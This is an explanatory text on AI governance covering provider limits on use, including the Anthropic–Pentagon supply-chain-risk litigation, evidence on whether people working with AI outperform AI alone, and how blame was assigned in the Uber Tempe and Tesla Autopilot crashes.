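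A doctor departs from the label for the benefit of the patient, who can usually refuse, and risks a malpractice claim or the loss of a licence. A retailer's recruiters have a weaker claim to the same freedom, even though they know their shops better than the chatbot's maker does. They act for the retailer, and the applicant may not know that a chatbot is involved and has no relationship with them comparable to a patient's with a doctor.

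The two cases also differ in scale and feedback. A surgeon treats one patient at a time and usually sees how that patient recovers, while the retailer could apply a bad prompt to 10,000 applicants in a day and never learn how the rejected ones would have performed in the job. Off-label use also presupposes an authorised use. The FDA has authorised the device for at least one, whereas a general-purpose chatbot, as Schnurr points out, usually has no assessed purpose to depart from.

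The maker of a bone screw can't stop a surgeon from putting it in a spine once a hospital has bought it, but a company that runs an AI model on its own computers can block a use, change the model or withdraw it. This control makes the AI provider's limits easier to enforce, and it also gives customers a reason to fear them.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 a dispute over limits of use between Anthropic, the provider, and the US Department of Defense, the deployer, reached the courts. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for "all lawful purposes", including the most sensitive military and intelligence work, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). Anthropic insisted on assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person's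 approval. The government refused any restrictions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026).

The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that allows the government to exclude a company from government contracts and restrict its role in other contractors' supply chains. The Pentagon made two designations under different statutes, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief, and the company challenged them in two courts. The legal site Lawfare describes the reach of each statute.

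| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts within reach | Defense Department contracts | Potentially all federal contracts |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington, DC |
| First ruling in 2026 | 26 March: suspended the designation | 8 April: declined to suspend it |
| Main ruling | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: designation upheld, 2–1 |

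Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had not given it a fair process before acting. She thought the record was inconsistent with a genuine fear that the company would sabotage its own software. Lin acknowledged that the government is "certainly owed deference on weighty issues of national security", according to MLex's *Trump administration actions against Anthropic 'illegal and baseless,' US judge rules* (2026). MeriTalk reports that she permanently blocked the designation but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier by lawful means.

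The appeals court in Washington had left the other designation in place in April, though it accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). The government later told the appeals judges that Lin's ruling did not help Anthropic because the two designations were "distinct agency actions", according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026).

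The majority upheld the second designation in September. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November. The two rulings concern different statutes, so both can be in force at once. Anthropic has defeated the designation under the narrower statute but remains subject to the one under the broader.

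In both cases, the courts had to decide what the government may do to a supplier that will not give up its own limits on military AI. Neither case was about who should set such limits, so that disagreement remains.

The government's best argument is that public institutions, not suppliers, have the authority to set limits. Voters can remove a president, Congress can cut off money for a weapon, and courts can stop an illegal search, but none of them chose Anthropic's board. If each supplier set its own conditions, what a soldier may do could depend on whose software was running. Allowing "all lawful purposes" would also leave the law's limits in place. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in November that AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and a Pentagon lawyer could argue that AI companies should too.

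The government also has a practical concern, because a unit that plans an operation around Claude needs to know that the model will still work the next morning, even if the supplier dislikes the operation. Lawfare finds that the designation went beyond the statute, but concedes that Claude poses some worrying problems of supplier reliability from the government's perspective. A refusal by the model, or an update at a bad moment, could disrupt an operation even if Anthropic did not intend to sabotage anything.

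Anthropic's best reply is that refusing to sell something is different from governing. A company that won't supply software for autonomous weapons doesn't stop the Pentagon from building or buying them. Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals court that if the model doesn't meet its needs, the government can choose not to buy it. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) also reports the company's warning that the principle at stake affects every federal contractor whose views the government dislikes.

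This reply is a strong argument against the designation, but a weaker defence of the limits themselves if only two or three companies make models good enough for the work. If all of them refused, the effect would be close to a veto.

The better argument for the limits is that allowing any "lawful" use may permit too much. Legislators wrote many surveillance laws when people had to read the records, and the cost of paying those readers kept most people from being watched. An agency that lawfully holds millions of records could now use software to combine them into a profile of each person. On weapons, a 2023 Pentagon directive called for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the Pentagon can revise its own directives, so a promise in a contract would have bound it more firmly.

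Even so, a company's voluntary limits are an unreliable substitute for legislation. Anthropic's next chief executive could drop both limits, and a competitor may never have set any. A company that can forbid the use of its AI in autonomous weapons could also forbid its use in a lawful rescue operation for fear of bad publicity.

### Knowledge, authority and the cost of harm

A provider has a stronger case for setting a limit when it is warning about a defect in its model than when it objects to the purpose of the use. The two limits that Anthropic wanted illustrate this. A limit on autonomous weapons can rest on the claim that the model makes too many mistakes. Anthropic has much of the relevant evidence, and the limit could lapse if the model improved. A limit on mass surveillance rests mainly on a view about how a state should treat its citizens. Anthropic knows no more about that than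 anyone else, and a more accurate model would only make the surveillance more effective.

Even knowledge about defects is often divided among the parties involved. Schnurr describes a hospital that connects AI systems from different vendors. One estimates each patient's risk before an operation, and another uses that estimate to set how readily it raises an alarm on the ward afterwards. The first vendor releases an update that makes its estimates more accurate for elderly patients. The unchanged alarm system may then perform worse, because its maker tested it with the old estimates. The first vendor knows about the update and the hospital knows about the connection, but someone has to combine these facts to recognise the problem. The Act does not directly oblige a company that modifies a system to tell the original provider, and a provider with many customers may know little about how they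 use its product.

Authority matters less between two private companies. If the chatbot's maker forbids its use in hiring, the retailer can look for another chatbot, and neither has exceeded its powers. The applicants have no say, and only the legislature can claim to represent them. But a legislature can limit only the uses it has thought of. Under the Commission's draft, a system that scores the owner of an unincorporated business from business data alone is not high-risk. If the bank starts scoring restaurant owners this way, it could breach the software company's limits even though the Act has no equivalent limit.

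When the customer is an army, the dispute is mostly about who has the authority to set limits, and "the government" is too broad a term for one side of it. A defence department that demands access for every lawful use is separate from the legislature, which may never have considered the use in question. If limits on public power belong in law, Congress should write them. That is an argument against a supplier's veto, and equally against leaving the matter to the Pentagon. Until Congress acts, a supplier's refusal to sell is a crude limit, but the government can still buy elsewhere and Congress can still legislate.

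The remaining disagreement is about who pays for harm. Suppose the bank uses its consumer scores for 1,000 restaurant owners and saves €20 of an officer's time on each, or €20,000 in total. The scores lead to ten additional wrongful refusals. Each costs the bank €1,000 in lost business and costs the applicant €3,000, because the next lender charges more. Overall, the bank is €10,000 better off, the ten applicants are €30,000 worse off, and the software company receives the same fee as it would have without the refusals.

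Without outside intervention, the bank would continue even if it knew the figures perfectly. It would have a financial reason to stop only if it had to pay more than a third of the applicants' losses. If the software company had to pay for the losses instead, it would have reason to forbid this use, as well as safer uses that earn it nothing extra. Liability therefore works best when it falls on whoever can compare the benefit with the harm. Here, that is the bank, provided the software company has told it about the error rate.

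Liability is a much weaker restraint in the military case. US law largely shields the armed forces from claims by people harmed in their operations, and it often gives their contractors a defence too. People under secret surveillance may never learn that they have a claim. Neither the Pentagon nor its supplier would pay for most of the harm, so a limit would have to be in place before use begins.

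## Whether a person working with AI does better than AI alone

Even if the law, the contract and the bank's own policy allow the scoring system for consumer loans, the bank still has to decide whether officers should review the scores. In well over a hundred experiments comparing people and AI working together with each working alone, the two together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. This casts doubt on an assumption often made by people who favour review, that an officer with a score will make fewer mistakes than the system alone.

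The company that sells the scores could still truthfully advertise that officers make better decisions with them than without them. This augmentation is a good reason to show officers the scores if they are going to decide anyway. But the bank can justify human review on grounds of accuracy only if there is synergy, meaning that officers using the scores are also more accurate than the scores alone. An experiment can show synergy only if it measures the AI alone, and most experiments don't.

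### What the experiments found on average

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 26 October 2026) is the most recent large collection of results. It is a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many experiments. AI agents did nearly all of the searching, reading and data extraction. From 15,495 records, they selected 420 papers about people who performed a task with and without generative AI, and extracted 1,955 effect sizes.

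An effect size puts a difference into a common unit, so researchers can average results from experiments that measured different things. Vaccaro and colleagues used Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two groups' average results by the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual results) and corrects for small samples. If the standard deviation on a test is 10 points, a g of 0.5 means a difference of 5 points.

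People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53, or 5.3 points on that test. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would do better than about 70% of people without it. Only 171 effect sizes, from 54 experiments, also included results for the AI alone. In these, the person and AI together did worse than whichever did better alone, by 0.35 (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52). The gap shrank to 0.20 when the researchers left out eight unusual experiments, but it remained statistically significant.

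The same three researchers had found a similar pattern two years earlier. Their review, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), covered 106 experiments by other researchers, published between January 2020 and June 2023. The two collections share almost no studies.

| | 2024 review | October 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems | Mostly not generative | Generative |
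| Effect sizes | 370 | 1,955, of which 171 include the AI alone |
| Pair compared with the person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Pair compared with the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |

A person working with AI can easily do better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone. Suppose an AI answers 90% of questions correctly and a person answers 70% correctly. If the person follows the AI in a random half of their disagreements, the pair will get 80% right. To do better than the AI, the person has to know which of its answers to reject.

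In one trial, doctors using GPT-4 did worse at diagnostic reasoning than GPT-4 alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment, by Goh and colleagues, in which doctors' median score was 74% without GPT-4 and 76% with it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

In the 2024 review, the result depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was better at the task alone. According to Margondai and colleagues, where people were better, the pair beat them by 0.46, and where the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI by 0.54. A person who knows the task well can reject bad advice and still use the AI to catch an occasional slip, but a person who is worse at the task than the AI has to judge advice they couldn't have produced themselves. If this pattern still holds, people will add accuracy to fewer tasks as AI improves.

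The 2026 results fit this explanation. People gained most from AI on tasks where the AI alone outperformed them, especially when they had to make decisions rather than create something. If accuracy is all that matters, the case for leaving the person out is also strongest on these tasks.

### Dividing the work, and the limits of the averages

Vaccaro and colleagues also found more augmentation (p = 0.005) and more synergy (p = 0.031) in experiments where people and AI divided the work, for example by taking different subtasks. This gives some support to the view that the bank should give officers their own part of the job instead of having them approve scores.

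However, nobody assigned the experiments at random to divided or undivided work. Whatever makes some tasks easier to split may also make them suit AI better. Researchers who plan a careful division may also choose better participants or give them clearer instructions. Vaccaro and colleagues examined one feature at a time, without correcting for the number of features, and call this part of their analysis exploratory. If they had tested twenty features that made no difference, about one would have reached p = 0.05 by chance. "More" synergy can also mean a smaller loss, since a g of −0.1 is higher than a g of −0.4.

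The evidence that explanations help has the same weakness. People gained more from AI that explained its answers, but the studies that included explanations may have differed from the others in many other ways. A better test would give two randomly assigned groups the same task and AI, and change only the feature being tested.

The averages are also poor forecasts for any particular job, because more than 90% of the variation between results reflected real differences between experiments rather than chance. Smaller experiments reported larger gains over people alone, which can happen when journals prefer impressive results. There was no significant sign of this pattern when the pair was compared with the better of the person or the AI working alone. However, that comparison uses whichever of them scored higher, and in a small experiment luck has probably raised that score a little, so the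 pair is compared with a slightly inflated score.

The AI agents could also have made mistakes. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage themselves. They also had an AI model from another company recheck random samples, and its decisions matched 90% of those on titles and abstracts and 83% of those on full papers. It found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes in the figures it checked. These checks are reassuring but too small to rule out errors that would matter.

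The age of the AI systems is a more serious limit. Vaccaro and colleagues accepted only peer-reviewed papers, and researchers often need a year or more to run an experiment and publish it, so few of the systems they covered can be as capable as the best models of late 2026. A stronger AI leaves people fewer errors to correct, which would make synergy harder to achieve. But it may also be better at showing people where it is unsure, so we can't infer from the results for older systems whether newer ones will produce synergy.

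### The condition for beating the AI

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) derives the exact conditions for synergy on yes-or-no questions. In its model, the person makes a first judgement, the AI gives its own answer, and a final decision combines the two. In the simplest version, if the person and the AI agree, their shared answer is always the final decision.

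The final decision can then differ from the AI's answer only when the person overrules it, so the arithmetic is the same as for overrides of Meehl's formulas:

pair's errors = AI's errors − AI's errors corrected + AI's right answers overturned

The pair beats the AI alone only if the AI errors that the person corrects outnumber the right answers they overturn. Campagner and colleagues call this condition Human Correction. For the pair to beat the person alone, the errors that the AI corrects must outnumber the right judgements it leads the person to abandon, a condition called Algorithmic Correction.

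They prove that synergy occurs if and only if both conditions hold, provided the final decision follows the person and the AI whenever they agree. If the AI is more accurate than the person, Human Correction is enough, because a pair that beats the AI also beats the person.

Suppose that the bank's system errs on 50 of 1,000 applications, and that the officers' first judgements are wrong on 80. The outcomes might look like this:

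| Officer's first judgement | AI's answer | Final decision | Applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 895 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 35 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 20 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 15 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 10 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 25 |

The officers correct 15 of the AI's errors and overturn 20 of its right answers, so the pair makes 50 − 15 + 20 = 55 errors. That is 25 fewer than the officers would make alone and 5 more than the AI would make alone.

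These officers usually accept the AI's answer when it is right and they are wrong (35 cases out of 55), and usually keep their own when they are right and the AI is wrong (15 out of 25). Researchers often call this behaviour "appropriate reliance", and many treat it as the goal of a good partnership. Campagner and colleagues prove that appropriate reliance doesn't guarantee synergy, and it doesn't produce synergy in this example.

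The reason is that the AI gives far more right answers than wrong ones. The officers overrule 30% of its wrong answers and only 2.1% of its right ones, so they are about 14 times as likely to overrule a wrong answer as a right one. To do better than the AI alone, they would have to be more than 19 times as likely, because the AI gives 950 right answers and 50 wrong ones. If the AI erred on only 10 applications in 1,000, they would have to be more than 99 times as likely. So as an AI improves, a reviewer whose skill stays the same could go from improving the results to making them worse.

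People don't always keep an answer they share with the AI, though. A doctor and an AI may both see a fracture at first, but the doctor may look again and decide there isn't one. The change helps only if the shared answer was wrong, and otherwise introduces an error. In the general version of the theorem, the pair's corrections must outweigh any net damage from abandoning shared answers.

### Seven studies of doctors, and the "dominance trap"

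Campagner and colleagues checked these conditions against data from seven clinical studies. In each study, doctors recorded their own diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and then made a final decision. The last two columns of the table give the number of disagreements in which the doctor kept to their own judgement.

| What the doctors assessed | Doctors first | AI alone | Final decision | Rightly overruled the AI | Wrongly overruled the AI |
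|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 | 238 |
| Heart tracings (ECGs) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 | 102 |
| Possible bleeding in the gut | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 | 649 |
| Inflammation of the small bowel | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 | 350 |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 | 9 |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 | 345 |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 | 251 |

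Synergy appeared in the last three studies, where the doctors on their own were at least slightly more accurate than the AI. In the other four, the AI was more accurate, and when the doctors overruled it, they were wrong more often than right. In the small bowel study, doctors using the AI gave only 21 fewer correct answers than the AI on its own, across 4,480 decisions.

In those four studies, doctors working with AI did worse than the AI alone mainly because they listened to it too little. They kept their answer in 59% to 84% of cases where they were wrong and the AI was right, and in 85% to 91% of cases where they were right and the AI was wrong. Campagner and colleagues, who report these counts, call the pattern in the studies a "dominance trap". They suggest that people who work with a much stronger AI become too reliant on it and stop correcting it. That may happen elsewhere, but it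 fits these counts poorly.

By contrast, the doctors who assessed colorectal lesions stood firm in only 64% of the cases where they were right and the AI was wrong, but they accepted 77% of its corrections, and their final decisions were more accurate than those of the doctors or the AI alone. So the trap seems real, in that people add less to a stronger AI, but it can occur without anyone becoming passive. The ratio of right to wrong answers may explain most of it.

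The order of events may also have mattered, because a doctor who has just written down a diagnosis may be reluctant to withdraw it. Green mentioned a preliminary decision as a possible protection against automation bias, but these figures suggest that it could have a drawback. The studies can't show how large the drawback is, because none of the seven compared this arrangement with one in which doctors saw the AI's answer first.

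Five of the seven studies also used simulated AI, so the researchers could choose its answers and error rate. The studies of spinal X-rays and colorectal lesions used real systems. The spinal study produced the largest gain, about nine percentage points, but it included only seven orthopaedists and 288 decisions. Campagner and colleagues present all seven studies as illustrations of their theory rather than as a controlled test of it.

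### When people trust the AI too much

In other experiments, people made the opposite mistake and followed wrong suggestions. In a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues, radiologists assessed mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Margondai and colleagues report that the radiologists' accuracy fell from roughly 80% to between 20% and 45% when the suggestions were wrong. Experienced radiologists were also affected, though less than others.

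This is strong evidence of automation bias, because the researchers controlled which suggestions were wrong. It doesn't show how much harm the bias does in ordinary work, since that depends on how often the AI is wrong. A fall in accuracy from 80% to 30% on wrong suggestions means 50 fewer correct answers per 1,000 cases if the AI is wrong in 10% of them, but only 5 fewer if it is wrong in 1%.

A field experiment with recruiters supports the idea that a better AI can make people less careful. Dell'Acqua gave some recruiters a high-quality AI for evaluating CVs and others a deliberately worse one. According to Margondai and colleagues, the recruiters with the better AI examined the CVs less carefully and performed worse. Unlike the people in the four clinical studies, these recruiters seemed to put less effort into the work.

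In the experiment, the recruiters who used the weaker AI stayed alert. A bank can't reasonably buy a bad scoring system to keep its officers alert, but it could get some of the same benefit by inserting a few cases with known errors. Margondai and colleagues recommend this to check whether reviewers are rubber-stamping the AI's scores. If officers catch 3 of 10 inserted false scores, the bank has a rough measure of their attention, and it can correct the other 7 before any applicant receives a letter.

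Feedback may be a more practical remedy. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* re-examines the 74 studies behind the 2024 review and reports that most of the experiments gave participants little chance to learn in which cases the AI was reliable. Experiments that combined explanations with feedback on the outcome tended to show synergy, while those that gave explanations without feedback tended to show losses. One plausible reason is that an explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing, and only feedback teaches people which explanations to distrust.

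This finding also comes from comparing separate experiments, so it has the same weakness as the finding about divided work, and the paper calls for experiments that vary the feedback directly. The finding would be hard to apply to lending, because loan officers get no feedback on the loans they refuse and may wait years for feedback on the loans they approve.

Margondai and colleagues combined computer simulations with data from 557 people who make decisions in organisations. They found that transparency features helped people judge when to trust the AI but made some feel less autonomous. A bank that adds explanations to every score should therefore measure whether decisions improve, because officers' opinions of the explanations are a poor guide to this.

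### Two medical studies with different gaps

Neither of two large medical studies from 2026 compared a person working with AI to AI alone, although the studies are easily read as supporting opposite conclusions. In a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, radiologists working with AI did better than radiologists alone. In a Microsoft study of difficult diagnoses, AI alone did far better than doctors alone.

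*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) describes the Swedish trial. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each woman's scans without AI. In the other group, an AI system determined whether one or two radiologists would read the scans and helped the radiologists detect suspicious areas.

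The AI thus determined whether one or two radiologists read each scan. This resembles the deferral rule, except that that rule assigns each case to either the AI or a person. Earlier results from the trial showed a 44% cut in radiologists' reading work (*AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers*, ICT&health, 2026). If that figure counts individual readings, about 88 in every 100 women had one reader and 12 had two.

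The trial's main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of the last one. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial met its goal of showing that the rate with AI was not more than 20% higher. Screening also found 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and it correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer in both groups.

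This is unusually good evidence for a hospital, because the trial was randomised and very large, and it measured real cancers in ordinary screening. It shows that one way of dividing the work can cut the reading by nearly half and find more cancers than two radiologists working without AI.

No group in the trial had its scans read by AI alone, so the trial does not show synergy. The AI might have done better or worse without radiologists. The trial also can't separate the benefit of sorting the scans from the benefit of marking suspicious areas. The result comes from one product, version 1.7.0 of a system called Transpara, as Hall (2026) notes in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*. A newer version could change how much the radiologists add.

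Microsoft's researchers tested doctors and AI separately on simulated cases. Their test, first described in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), turns 304 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step exercises. A doctor or an AI starts with limited information, asks questions, orders tests and decides when to give a diagnosis. A separate language model holds the case file and releases only the facts that the doctor or AI requests.

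The published study appeared in *Science* on 22 October 2026. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has several AI "doctors" propose diagnoses and debate them, and it weighs the value of each test against its cost. The Korean journalist 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, gives the results:

| Who diagnosed | Difficult journal cases | Emergency cases |
|---|---|---|
| MAI-DxO alone | 83% | 80% |
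| Doctors with textbooks and internet search | 36% | – |
| Doctors without references | 22% | – |
| Doctors in the emergency comparison | – | 47% |

The gap was large even when doctors could look things up. However, 박, citing the technology site TechCrunch, reports that the doctors were internists and general practitioners, while specialists or teams usually handle such difficult cases in a hospital. The gap might be smaller if the comparison were with those specialists. *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that the simulation did not establish what would happen to patients.

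The study shows that the AI can carry out a whole diagnostic process, including choosing questions and tests. This weakens the case for dividing diagnosis so that the doctor gathers the facts and the AI interprets them. But the journal cases came from doctors who had already examined the patients, run the tests and written up the results. A person is still needed for tasks such as feeling an abdomen or noticing that a patient is hiding something.

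The study also did not test doctors working with MAI-DxO. A doctor with the final say would improve on the AI only by correcting more of its wrong answers than they overturned right ones, which is probably hard. At 83%, the system is right on about 252 of the 304 cases and wrong on 52. If the doctor corrected 10 of the 52 errors but overturned 11 of the 252 right answers, or just over 4%, the pair would do worse than the AI alone. Correcting a diagnosis is also harder than correcting a yes-or-no answer, because a doctor who rightly rejects the AI's diagnosis may replace it with another wrong one.

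A specialist might still pass that test, and so might a generalist who learned which kinds of case the system gets wrong. Microsoft has begun a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, according to 박. The study could measure synergy only if it recorded both what the AI would have done alone and what the doctors decided with its help.

### How to settle the question for one task

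A bank can collect its own data instead of relying on averages from other people's experiments. For each application, it can record the officer's judgement before seeing the score, the AI's answer and the final decision. It then has to find out which answers were right.

If the final decision always matches the AI's answer when the officer agrees with it, the bank can compare the officer and AI together with the AI alone by checking only the overrides. Every other decision would be the same without the officer. In the example above, that means checking 35 applications in 1,000. But to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as 15 wrong answers corrected against 20 right answers overturned, the bank would need about 11,000 applications. With only a few hundred, the worse option could easily appear better.

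To learn which overrides were right, the bank would have to grant some of the loans that the AI recommends and the officer refuses, perhaps a randomly chosen half. It would also have to wait to see whether the borrowers repay, and by then it may be using a new scoring system.

Overrides can't show whether a different division of work would be better. To find out, the bank would have to assign applications at random to three arrangements: the AI alone, an officer who reviews every score, and a split in which officers decide the unusual cases by themselves. The experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues collected suggest that the split is worth testing, but only a randomised comparison could show whether dividing the work causes any difference in results.

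Even clear synergy might not justify the cost. In *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) object that the usual definition ignores the size of the gain and the effort it takes. If a review still costs €20 and a wrong decision €1,000, reviewing 1,000 applications costs as much as 20 wrong decisions. The reviews would save money only if the officers reduced the AI's 50 errors to fewer than 30. Removing two or three errors would count as synergy but lose money, although an applicant who would otherwise be wrongly refused might think the reviews worth paying for.

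Ferrario and colleagues also point out that an average gain can hide losses for particular groups. Officers might correct many errors about salaried applicants while overturning right answers about seasonal workers. The bank should therefore count corrected errors and overturned right answers separately for each group and for each type of error (wrongful refusals and bad loans). It should keep recording these counts after the trial, because any update to the scoring system can change them.

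## Cases of disputed or misplaced responsibility

A bank that counts how often its officers correct the AI's errors learns how accurate the two are together, but it still has to decide who is responsible for the errors that remain. Organisations sometimes hold a person responsible who could have done little to prevent the error, and occasionally they try to hold the AI responsible.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes cases in which the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure they had limited power to prevent. Elish calls this operator a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Blaming the operator protects the technology's reputation.

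One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away, but the operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the tank that was losing water, so they had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. Managers had also known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the trouble. Newspapers nevertheless blamed human error. After the crash of Air France Flight 447, American news outlets also focused on the pilots. Airbus already knew that the speed probes on that model could ice up and had begun to replace them, but it had not yet replaced the ones on the aircraft that crashed.

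The operators and pilots made serious mistakes, which Elish doesn't deny, but Elish argues that they received more blame than their share of control justified. Elish is writing about public perceptions rather than legal liability, so a court may divide responsibility more fairly than the newspapers did.

Operators do not always get the blame. In the 1980s, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. Its screen indicated that it had delivered no dose, so technicians repeated the treatment. The manufacturer was sued, and the press reported a computer error. Elish notes that the technicians could not have seen the malfunction, and that investigators had months to find the cause before the accidents became widely known.

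The opposite failure occurs when an organisation treats the machine as answerable. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum listed "blaming the computer" as one of the barriers to accountability. A computer can't pay damages or lose a licence, so the injured person has nobody to claim from.

In each case below, it helps to ask what role each party had, what it could control, who bore the consequences, and what division of roles would have been better.

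### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and Rafaela Vasquez sat at the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last few seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

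| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 | Vasquez looks down |
| 5.6 | The system detects Herzberg, but never identifies her as a pedestrian or predicts her path |
| 3.9 | Herzberg comes within an attentive driver's normal field of view |
| About 2 | Last moment at which full braking would have stopped the car in time |
| 1.2 | The system determines that a collision is imminent, but its design leaves the response to Vasquez |
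| About 1 | Vasquez looks up |
| 0.02 | Vasquez begins to steer away |

Vasquez could have prevented the crash. According to the NTSB, she streamed a television show on her phone throughout the trip and looked down for nearly a third of that time. Her lawyers disputed this, saying the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat while she looked at a work messaging program on another phone. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause.

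Uber controlled almost everything else. It had switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking because their radar might have interfered with Uber's equipment. Its software would brake in an emergency only if that could prevent a crash, not to make one less severe. About five months earlier, Uber had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Uber was relying on one person to stay alert while watching a machine that usually worked. Bainbridge had written in 1983 that people do this badly. The NTSB listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators among the contributing factors, along with Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

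Prosecutors declined to charge Uber and charged only Vasquez, with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). The prosecutor said that she had "one job and one job only". Her lawyer argued that Uber had made an eventual crash inevitable by putting her in the car without a second employee.

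Uber later adopted a better arrangement. It put two operators in each car again and installed cameras that send an alert when the driver looks away for several seconds. It kept the Volvo's safety systems on and let its own software brake even when a crash was unavoidable. In a reconstruction by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle testing centre, an unmodified Volvo of the same model either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed considerably before hitting it. With these safeguards, Herzberg might have survived even though the operator was distracted.

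Elish's description of the crash as a likely moral crumple zone, written before the NTSB finished its investigation, is only partly right. Unlike the operators at Three Mile Island, Vasquez had a clear view of the danger and enough time to act. Her conviction is defensible, but it covers only a small part of what went wrong. The NTSB investigates causes and does not assign legal fault, so it could not settle who was legally responsible for the rest.

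### Tesla's Autopilot on a rural road

The jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* could divide the fault between the driver and the company. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He ran through a T-junction at 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside it. The impact killed her and seriously injured him.

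Autopilot could steer within a lane and adjust the car's speed, but the driver had to watch the road at all times. The owner's manual said that the steering function was "intended for use only on highways and limited-access roads". The road to the junction was a two-lane rural road where people often walked or parked, but McGee could still use Autopilot there. These facts come from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). Tesla had not built the car to restrict the steering function to the roads it was intended for.

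McGee did a great deal wrong. Autopilot limited the car to 45 miles per hour on that road, but he overrode the limit by pressing the accelerator, and the car displayed a warning that its cruise control would not brake. He then dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car detected the stop sign, the SUV and a pedestrian, but did not warn him or apply its emergency brakes.

Autopilot had given McGee 23 "strikeouts" for inattention in three months. He often responded by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and continuing with Autopilot on. Tesla recorded this misuse but did not significantly restrict his access.

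Both sides accepted that, in the last five seconds, McGee was in a better position than Tesla to avoid the crash. Tesla had control in the preceding months, when it decided where Autopilot would work and what would happen to drivers who kept ignoring it. In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%.

The jury set compensation for the victims' losses at $129 million. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that Tesla's third came to about $43 million, with $19.5 million for Benavides' estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. McGee had already settled with both. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which make up more than four fifths of Tesla's $243 million total.

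Tesla says a pre-trial agreement limits punitive damages to three times its own share of the compensation, which would reduce its total bill to $172 million. The plaintiffs say the limit is three times the full $129 million in compensation, which would leave the award unchanged, according to Michigan Public's *A jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million* (2025).

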